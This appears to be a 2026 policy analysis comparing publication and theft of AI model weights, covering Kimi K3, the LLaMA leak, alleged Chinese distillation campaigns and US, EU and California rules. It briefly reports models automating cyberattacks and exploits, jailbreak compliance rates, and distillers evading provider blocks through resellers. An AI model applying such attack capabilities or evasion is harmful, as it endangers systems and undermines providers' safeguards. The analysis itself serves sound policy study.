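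Few small laboratories could have trained a model comparable to K3, and its publication gave them one to inspect and modify. But a group that can rent only a few chips cannot run the whole model, so a smaller open model may be more useful to it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that 80% of start-ups using open models already rely on Chinese ones.

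**Criminals.** K3 was a moderate step up from GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 in the simulated attack and whose safeguards had done little to hinder AISI's tests. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had overtaken K3 and led the open models on Epoch AI's hacking index. It had also turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 per attack, before users received the updates.

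Defenders with access to the best closed models gained little from Kimi K3, since those models were better at finding flaws. Defenders who could not get or afford them gained a useful tool on the same day as the attackers. AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, but this helps only those who have the closed models or can benefit from fixes others make with them.

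The direct gains from publishing K3 were limited because good open models already existed. In AI research, the groups that gained most had many chips but no comparable model. Criminals gained a few months' progress over earlier open models.

### Amodei's argument and the industry letter

Within days of K3's launch, reports emerged that some American officials wanted to stop companies in the United States from using Chinese open models. The administration also considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter against such restrictions, dated 24 July, which had 77 signatories by PPC Land's count. Google and OpenAI signed after first holding back, leaving Anthropic the only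 frontier laboratory that declined.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that kept their code secret and now supports most of the internet. Its signatories argue that open models widen access, strengthen competition, give customers more control and make safeguards easier to develop. They also argue that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers.

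Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in an essay published by Anthropic. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or severe repression. He writes that whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

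Amodei's secondary fear is that many people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. Openness does matter here, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. But Amodei opposes banning American companies from using published models, since the criminals who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

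Anthropic instead wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

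The claim that openness is irrelevant to the first danger is sound for a model like K3, because the Chinese state could have used the weights even if Moonshot had kept them private. Publication may even have reduced that danger slightly by showing American laboratories how Moonshot built such a strong model with limited computing power.

The claim fails if the model is American, because publication would give the Chinese government weights it would otherwise have to steal. Amodei's essay is about Chinese models and doesn't discuss this case, but its reasoning about chips and distillation assumes that American models are worth keeping from China.

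Amodei and the letter's signatories agree on several benefits of open weights. They disagree mainly about whether open weights help attackers more than defenders. Amodei thinks attackers could have a large advantage in biology, because a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter's historical comparison with open-source software is weak here, since that software has not usually given attackers an ability that defenders needed years to counter. The letter's argument is more plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, though the Firefox result shows that attackers can exploit a flaw after it is repaired but before users receive the fix.

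Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. But Google and OpenAI, which also sell closed models, signed the letter, so commercial interest doesn't predict each company's position very well.

The proposed ban would have been poorly targeted at the danger from open weights, because it would have applied to businesses, the recipients least likely to misuse K3, and left every copy elsewhere in place. Chatham House argues that a similar British ban would most hurt firms that cannot afford the large American laboratories' fees. Sanctions that discouraged Chinese companies from publishing their next models could do more to prevent misuse, but would not stop the Chinese state from using those models.

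### The parity argument

Supporters of publication have a stronger reply to the equivalence claim than any in the letter. They can argue that theft gives one actor an advantage over everyone else, whereas publication gives no one an advantage because everyone gets the same weights. By this argument, publication should be much safer than theft if the main danger is that one state or company will dominate the others.

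The argument assumes that equal access to weights means equal ability to use them. In an invented example, a leading laboratory has 100 units of computing power, a rival state has 50, the other large companies have 150 between them, and a small laboratory has 1. Each unit does three times as much research with the leader's new model as with the older model everyone else uses. Research output is computing power multiplied by this factor, which is 3 for the leader and 1 for everyone else.

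| | Leader | Rival state | Other large companies | Small laboratory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps the model | 300 | 50 | 150 | 1 | 501 |
| Rival state steals it | 300 | 150 | 150 | 1 | 601 |
| Leader publishes it | 300 | 150 | 450 | 3 | 903 |

Theft and publication help the rival equally against the leader, whose advantage falls from 6:1 to 2:1 either way. After a theft, though, the rival is as strong as all the other large companies combined, whereas after publication they remain, together, three times as strong as the rival. The parity argument is right about this, and it is an advantage of publication if the fear is that the thief will dominate.

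Even after publication, however, the small laboratory has a fiftieth of the rival's output and a hundredth of the leader's. Users with more chips can do more with the model, and the absolute gap between large and small users grows. Anyone without access to about 20 chips cannot run K3 at all.

These results assume that output rises in proportion to computing power. If it rose only with the square root, the leader would be about 1.4 times as productive as the rival after publication and 10 times, rather than 100 times, as productive as the small laboratory, so the three would be closer to parity. It is uncertain how much additional chips help with AI research, but experiments and large training runs need them, and ideas cannot fully replace them.

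Moonshot was unusual in publishing a strong model while short of chips. A richer company could run more copies of K3 and so do more research with it than Moonshot could. The leading American laboratories had little reason to use K3 because they had better models. Publication therefore shifted the advantage towards organisations with large clusters but weaker models of their own, such as some cloud companies and states.

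If an American leader published its best model, its remaining advantage would be almost entirely in computing power. This would strengthen Amodei's case for chip controls, since chips would be the main thing left to control. If the rival in the example doubled its computing power to 100 units, it would catch up with the leader.

A thief's advantage lasts only until someone publishes an equally good model. If open models trail by four months, stealing a model that was already on sale would give the thief at most about four months of exclusive use, and less if the theft came late. Stealing an unreleased research model could give a much longer advantage.

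Parity also does nothing to reduce dangers that don't depend on who is ahead. A hospital is no safer from a criminal with a capable hacking model when other criminals have the model too. Publication also raises the whole field's research output to about one and a half times what it is after a theft, as the last column of the table shows. The same general speed-up counted against publishing Agent-2.

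## LLaMA and the distillation campaigns: models taken without permission and then published

Theft can also lead to publication, though the comparisons so far assume that a thief keeps the weights. In 2023 someone put Meta's LLaMA model on public file-sharing networks without permission. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of secretly copying abilities from closed American models, and several of the six publish the weights of their own models.

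### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's paper, the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most benchmarks, so it appealed to people with little hardware. Meta published the code for running the model but gave the weights only to applicants it approved, mostly researchers at universities, public bodies and industry labs. The licence barred commercial use.

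On 3 March, a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. Every approved applicant already had the complete file and could pass it on, so nobody had to break into Meta.

Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, which it defended as a balance between responsibility and openness. It also sent takedown notices. GitHub, where programmers share code, removed a popular script for downloading the weights, but people who had already downloaded them still had their copies. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that by 8 March the leak had set off an argument about whether AI research should be open at all.

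### Who built on the weights

On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop by storing each weight in four bits, shrinking the model to about four gigabytes. Three days later a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of the same model that follows instructions. The team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 example instructions and answers for less than $500, and fine-tuned LLaMA on them for less than $100. Five of the team's students compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. This is weak evidence of equal ability, because the prompts were mostly short and the judges had built Alpaca. Alpaca does show that outsiders could cheaply add a skill that Meta had left out.

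Alpaca was also an early case of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models, and Stanford gave this as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research.

Meta's licence still restrained people who respected it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary in the newsletter The Batch, noted that Stanford was withholding Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta. It concluded that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules, and argued for making such models widely available. If that is right, a leaked model has a worse mix of users than the same model would have if released, because criminals benefit just as much but companies cannot lawfully build products on it.

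Researchers found partial ways around this. At the end of March, a team from Berkeley and other universities announced Vicuna, which it had made by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. To respect Meta's licence, the team published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these to a copy of LLaMA, and the leaked copy worked.

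In an internal memo that became public in May, a Google researcher argued that within weeks hobbyists and academics had used the leaked model to solve problems that Google still considered major and unsolved, such as running a capable model on a phone. The researcher also called Meta the clear winner, since so many people were improving its design for free. This was one employee's opinion, but Meta did later gain from tools that outsiders first wrote for LLaMA.

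The leak's reach was much more like that of a release than a theft, and it resembled a theft mainly in law. Anyone could get the weights, everyone knew about them, and most of the visible work on them was public. Even a state that wanted LLaMA gained no lead over anyone else, and OpenAI launched the much stronger GPT-4 on 14 March.

LLaMA sped up AI research because people could study and modify it, but it could not do research itself. The lack of any well-documented disaster from LLaMA is therefore weak evidence about the effects of leaking a model that can. The speed of outsiders' work on LLaMA is a better guide. They made it smaller, cheaper and better at following instructions in ten days, and a research-capable model could do some of that work itself.

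### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how little the company had protected it, and that Meta had in effect given a powerful tool to people who would abuse it. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk beforehand.

The senators were judging a leak as if it had been a release. That is fair when the leak is a foreseeable result of the developer's own choices. It would be much less fair to a developer with SL3 security whose weights a state had stolen after a long operation. The harm could be the same, since it depends on who ends up with the weights, but the developer would be less responsible for it.

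On 18 July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download. Unlike the leak, the release included permission for commercial use by all but the very largest companies, a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests, and an account of Meta's safety tests. Meta had started training the model in January, before the leak, so the leak could not have prompted its development, though it may have influenced the licence.

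In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The French company Mistral confirmed that this was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. Mistral had made that private model by retraining Llama 2, which was already published.

### Six companies accused of copying

Developers commonly distil their own models. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). The dispute with China is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

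Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI, the American agencies for signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal policing, extended the allegation to six companies. They alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Alleging awareness is weaker than alleging that the state ordered the copying or took part in it. The table gives the agencies' account, with the part on Z.AI taken from Stan's (2026) summary in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

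| Company | When it copied, according to the agencies | American models that it copied from | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | V3, R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Step 4 |
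| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | GLM |

The weights of V3, R1, K2, K3 and M2 are public, as are those of many Qwen and GLM models.

American companies do not sell access to Claude or GPT in China. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies gained access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and through premium subscriptions shared by whole teams. If the provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. The companies especially wanted the models' written reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answer alone.

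Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, described two further methods. Some laboratories bought transcripts from resellers, who had often saved their customers' conversations without asking. Others secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories in China since February. All the campaigns targeted models sold to the public, and Anthropic had seen no attempts on its Mythos models, which the public cannot use.

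Distillation works only on models that a developer lets outsiders query, so a rival that wants an unreleased research model would still have to steal its weights or the methods behind it.

### China's reply and the quality of the evidence

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese open models, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used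 the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

The comparison with American companies is only partly sound. A developer that publishes its weights has usually given permission to build on them, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid this for their closed models. The agencies blur this difference by including OpenAI's openly licensed gpt-oss-20b in their list of models that Moonshot distilled.

American companies can be accused of a different double standard. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's February accusation with the $1.5 billion that the company agreed in 2025 to pay authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

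Chen and Li (2026) objected in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had given no evidence. The agencies did give details, including the models each company targeted, but published no logs that an outsider could check. They also date DeepSeek's copying for V3 and R1 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of its sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used these later models for updates to V3, but the agencies do not explain the discrepancy.

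The most specific dispute is about Kimi K3. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to develop it, and the agencies repeated this in September. Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* reported that researchers saw no evidence for such claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

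Xia's argument does not rule out distillation. Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot may have had up to six weeks. That is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but long enough to collect examples and use them in the last stage of training. Anthropic's September report supports the agencies a little, since it mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models, but it does not name the company.

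### How much distillation explains

The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. Toner, who testified in April, saw strong evidence that Chinese companies were doing it but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She said distillation is one step in a larger training process, and a developer can use it to speed up or skip some phases but not to steal a whole model. She considered other factors at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese scientists and the theft of trade secrets by hackers and insiders. She also acknowledged that public information is not enough to determine how large the effect is, and the agencies may know more than she did.

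The quantities fit both accounts. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If a company copied 10 billion tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, they would make up less than 0.1% of a training run that size, so most of the model's knowledge must come from elsewhere. But Alpaca showed that a small set of good examples can change what a model does with its knowledge. At $25 per million, 10 billion tokens would also cost $250,000, far less than working out the same skills through experiments.

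Better evidence may come from what happens when distillation becomes harder. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), by October Anthropic had stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that exposed Claude's reasoning. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Z.AI had missed the planned date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on the base of an older, smaller model. This suggests that distillation saves Chinese companies months, but that they can still make progress without it.

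Access to chips may matter more. The same report found that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to computing power abroad. A new American rule requires licences for much of that access.

### When a thief publishes

LLaMA became public because one of the people who had the file wanted it to be. The same could happen to weights that a hacker steals, so the harm of a theft is not limited to what the first thief does. In the notation of the dominance argument, *H(T)* is the harm if only the thieves have the weights and *H(E)* the harm if everyone does. If the chance that a stolen model later becomes public is *q*, the expected harm of a theft is

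(1 − *q*) × *H(T)* + *q* × *H(E)*.

If public access would be five times as harmful as the thief's exclusive access, and *q* is 20%, the theft is 1.8 times as bad as it would be if the thief were certain to keep the weights secret. As *q* approaches 1, the theft becomes as harmful as publication, apart from any delay. If the main danger is instead one actor's secret lead, *H(E)* may be smaller than *H(T)*, in which case a leak by the thief would reduce the harm.

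*q* depends on who steals the model. A state that stole a research model to get ahead would have good reason to keep it secret, but its own staff could leak it. If 200 of them can copy the file, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 18%. An extortionist might publish the weights if the developer refused to pay, and a criminal who sold copies would lose control of them, as Meta did with LLaMA.

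The developer can't estimate *q* well because it often doesn't know who stole the weights, or whether anyone did. This uncertainty is a reason to guard weights more strictly than the harm from the most likely thief would justify. It also weakens Google's case for recommending only SL2+ for models that could help people build weapons, because a capable thief might pass the weights on to people who could not have stolen them.

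### Ability published under another name

A company that steals weights could also retrain the model and release it as its own. Investigators might still recognise the original in the altered weights, as researchers who trace model ancestry hope to do. They can't do this with a distilled model, because it shares no weights with the original. The style of its answers can be a clue, and DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, but a model can also pick up both habits from the many ChatGPT transcripts on the web.

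If the agencies are right about K3, part of Fable 5's ability is now in a file that anyone can download, although Anthropic never chose to publish it. Moonshot allegedly used its sources to improve software engineering, mathematics and reinforcement learning, all of which are useful in AI research. K3 scored close to Fable 5 on tests of AI research, which fits the allegation but does not prove it, since Moonshot could have reached the same scores through its own work.

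A distilled model can gain the original's abilities without its refusals. When the American testing centre CAISI tried a well-known jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's R1-0528 went along with 94% of openly harmful requests and American models with only 8%, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

A developer loses little by publishing a model's abilities only if rivals have already published them. Distillation gives rivals an incomplete copy, some time after the original goes on sale, and the developer can still interfere by closing accounts or, as the agencies recommend, subtly altering its answers to suspected copiers. These measures are likely to flag legitimate customers too, as Toner warns, and they don't work against someone who already has the weights.

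Copied models are not always published. Anthropic observed in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models closed. If a company distils an American model and does not publish the result, the copied ability stays with that company and perhaps its government, much as it would if they had stolen the weights and kept them secret.

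## The US export rule of 2025 and the EU code of practice: published and secret weights in law

Governments have also had to decide whether to treat the publication of weights like their theft. The American export rule of January 2025 restricted transfers of secret weights to other countries but did not cover published weights. The EU's code of practice, finished that July, commits developers to protecting their weights until they publish them. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to report some thefts of weights.

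### The American threshold

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, put model weights under export control for the first time. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced secret models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single calculations by a chip), to any country. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would take about 70 million hours to perform that many, at a cost of about $140 million if each hour costs $2. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not think any existing model had reached the threshold but expected some to do so soon.

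BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the weights were going to one of a short list of allied countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that American and allied companies could still move their own weights to data centres in most other countries if the data centres met strict standards for computer security, physical security and staff. Nobody could send weights to China, Russia or other countries under an American arms embargo.

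BIS based the control partly on the risk of theft. It argued that sending an advanced model abroad, even to a vetted company in an allied country, makes hostile countries more likely to obtain it. It chose to control weights because a model's architecture and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while new weights require another expensive training run.

### Why published weights were exempt

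Under the same rule, a developer could publish the weights of any model, however capable, without a licence. BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of publication currently outweighed the risks. Under its exception for open release, Google would also weigh benefits against risks, but for each model, whereas BIS did so once for all models.

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) confirms that BIS also exempted secret models less powerful than the strongest published one, even if their training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. BIS reasoned that nobody planning to harm the United States would divert a weaker model when a stronger one was freely available. A secret model therefore needed a licence only if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations and at least as many as that of the strongest published model, so the threshold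 could rise as stronger models were published.

Suppose three companies hold secret models that took 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the strongest published model took 0.4 × 10²⁶, roughly the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. All three companies need licences to export their weights. If someone then publishes a model that took 5 × 10²⁶, the companies with the two smaller models no longer need licences. The rule applied wherever the publisher was based, so a company in China or any other country could have loosened American controls by publishing a large model.

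The number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of what a thief would gain by stealing it. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, so a published model could be more capable than a secret one that took more operations. The secret model would still need an export licence, though exporting it would give nobody a new ability. Conversely, a secret model that was much better at AI research could be exempt from the licence requirement because a badly trained published model had taken more operations.

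The same problem affects another exemption, for secret models that a company makes by training a published one further. These models were exempt if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or a tenth of the training total, whichever was larger. That allowance is worth about $14 million of computing time. Outsiders used far less computing to give Llama 3 405B the ability to reason at length, so a company could probably have improved a published model's research skills substantially, kept the result secret and exported it without a licence.

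### The 2024 report on open weights

The exemption followed work by another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but that restrictions might become appropriate later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

NTIA examined the marginal risk of open weights, meaning what they add to existing dangers. In its *Public Safety* chapter, it found that no model at the time, open or closed, helped people make biological or chemical weapons more than the internet already did. A weapon maker would also need materials, skill and a laboratory. NTIA was less certain about hacking, where many attack tools were already free and attackers might not bother to switch.

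NTIA listed several benefits of open models for defenders and researchers. A company can run an open model on sensitive data without sending it to a supplier, and independent auditors can check a developer's safety claims. But NTIA also noted that many developers do their most effective cyber defence work in-house.

NTIA acknowledged that nobody can feasibly reverse a release. It cited a comment by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, a model trained on genetic data. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre warned that a developer's choice to leave out a dangerous ability is therefore "far from final".

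This makes it risky to wait for evidence before restricting anything. Monitoring can give warning in time to stop a later model if danger grows gradually from one release to the next. But if one release suddenly lets anyone with a large cluster do AI research much faster, the evidence will come after the weights are public, and a new rule could only cover later models.

The NTIA report's summary also lists as a benefit that open weights bring more people, including those with few resources, into AI research and development. Supporters of the equivalence claim fear something close to this. But NTIA's argument about small participants does not easily apply to a model that does research itself, because such a model mainly helps those with many chips.

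### American policy since the withdrawal

The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these objections concerned how the rule treated published weights.

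The rule remained law for well over a year. In May 2026, GAO, Congress's auditor, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, even though Commerce was acting as if it were gone. BIS had formally repealed it by December, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

The Commerce Department now concentrates on chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres have needed a licence since 19 November to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop foreign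 data centres from becoming a way around its limits on shipping chips. Chip controls restrain both those who steal weights and those who download published ones, without settling whether publishing weights should be legal.

Commerce can still act against particular models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Commerce told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. It has since sold Fable models to the public again.

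The June order was stricter than the 2025 rule in that it treated use of a model on the developer's own servers as an export, even though users never receive the weights. The order worked only because Anthropic still had sole control of the weights.

### The EU code: guard the weights until they are public

The EU's AI Act requires developers to protect their most advanced general-purpose models adequately against cyberattacks. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It exempts many open-weight developers from some paperwork, but not those whose models pose systemic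 risk.

Companies that sign the chapter agree to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. They must specify which attackers their security should stop. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists some of the duties for unreleased models. Developers must keep a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights, prevent copying to unmanaged devices, protect the weights in storage and in transit, and inspect sensitive sites for unauthorised people and equipment.

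These duties end when anyone can download the weights or the developer securely deletes them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download. A thief would gain little by taking the weaker model when a better one is free, so the company should not have to pay to protect it. The American rule rested on the same reasoning but compared training operations, while the code compares capabilities, which are closer to what a thief cares about.

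It is also harder to apply, because one model is rarely better than another at everything. Kimi K3 was near the frontier on tests of AI research and well behind on hacking. A company might have a secret model that scores below K3 on most tests but is better at choosing experiments. If "inferior" refers to an overall score, the company could leave the weights unguarded, and a thief could take the ability that matters most for building a stronger model. The exemption makes sense only if the public model is at least as good in every area where theft would be dangerous.

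The exemption also ignores tampering, which a better public model does nothing to make harmless.

The text does not specify who must make the weights public for the duty to end. Read literally, it would end a company's duty to guard its model if a thief posted the model online, just as it would after a deliberate release. That is sensible, because guarding the original could no longer keep the model secret.

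A signatory that publishes a model's weights must still judge the overall systemic risk acceptable and report on its assessment to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the Act, before putting the model on the market. The model's safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the company plans to distribute the model. The code also covers AI research ability, since its definition of loss of control includes models that create or improve AI systems by themselves.

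The code therefore applies one standard, acceptable risk, to both theft and publication, and the same model can meet it if kept secret but fail it if published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm if outsiders got a model would be 100, whether by theft or by publication, and that the limit on expected harm is 5. If security keeps the chance of theft at 2%, the expected harm is 2 and the company may keep the model in secret. If the company publishes the model, the expected harm is 100, which is over the limit. The code thus turns the dominance argument into a rule, but lets a developer show that its particular release would be safe.

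How strict this is in practice depends on the developer, which makes the first judgement, and on how closely the AI Office checks that judgement. The code's drafters recognised that developers cannot easily monitor open models after release. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code instead encourages work before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. Its treatment of open weights therefore relies heavily on a judgement that nobody can correct after release.

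### California: theft counts when someone gets hurt

SB 53 applies to models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. As in the EU, the duty to protect weights ends when the developer releases them.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state copied a model and used it to speed up its own research, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision, because nobody would be hurt at first. The EU code is stricter. Signatories must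 report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the code gives the copying of weights out of the company as an example.

Publishing the same weights counts as a deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report about the model, as it would if it offered the model only through its own servers. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. Publishing the weights does not require an incident report.

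If a criminal steals a model's weights and uses the model to injure one person, the developer has to report it. The developer usually doesn't have to if the criminal downloaded published weights, because injuries from ordinary misuse count only when the harm is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. This difference makes some sense if the purpose is to expose weak security, but less if it is to help the state learn what dangerous models are doing.

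| | American export rule, 2025 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it protects secret weights | Licences for export and secure storage abroad | Security against attackers whom the developer specifies | Large developers publish their security practices |
| What publishing the weights requires | Nothing | A judgement that the risk is acceptable, and a report to the AI Office | A transparency report, as for any new model |
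| When the protection ends | On publication, or once someone publishes a model that took more training | On publication, or once a more capable model is downloadable | On release |

### May a company publish what it may not sell?

California and the EU regulate how developers behave. The American rule was meant to keep weights from specific recipients, which makes its exemption for published weights harder to defend. If Commerce had enforced the rule, a company with a model above the threshold could not have sold the weights to a Chinese company for $500 million, but it could have posted them online for the Chinese company to download for free.

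BIS argued that the benefits of exempting published weights outweighed the risks. A sale to one foreign company benefits few people beyond the buyer and the seller, while publication also benefits researchers, small firms and defenders everywhere. BIS could also expect that companies would rarely give away a model after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In early 2025 the strongest open models were below the rule's threshold, so the rule would not have covered them even without the exemption.

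That protection depends on companies' business plans, which can change. Moonshot published a near-frontier model while it was short of chips, and a state that could not buy a model might pay its developer to publish it.

The July 2026 industry letter on open weights, which Microsoft (2026) posted, adds that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because intruders can breach them and a few suppliers become single points of failure. The warning about weak security is fair, since secrecy does little to stop a state that is almost certain to steal a model, and publication would at least give others the same tool. But secrecy would still keep the model from everyone who could not steal it.

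Free speech is a stronger defence in the United States than elsewhere. American courts have treated computer source code as speech under the First Amendment, and judges are especially hostile to rules that require permission before publication. But in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Export regulations also still cover ready-to-use files for printing certain guns after someone posts them online. Weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is, because no person writes them and nobody can read them as an argument. Courts might uphold a narrow restriction, but they would probably strike down a broad ban on open models.

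The most common practical objection to restricting published weights is that the restrictions would be hard to enforce. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng's argument that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would only stop law-abiding American companies and researchers. This is true of copies already in circulation, and it was a good argument against the ban on Chinese models that some officials proposed after Kimi K3. It applies much less before publication, because only a few companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and the government knows who they are. The article argues that mandatory safety reviews would have no force unless the government could also restrict models that fail them.

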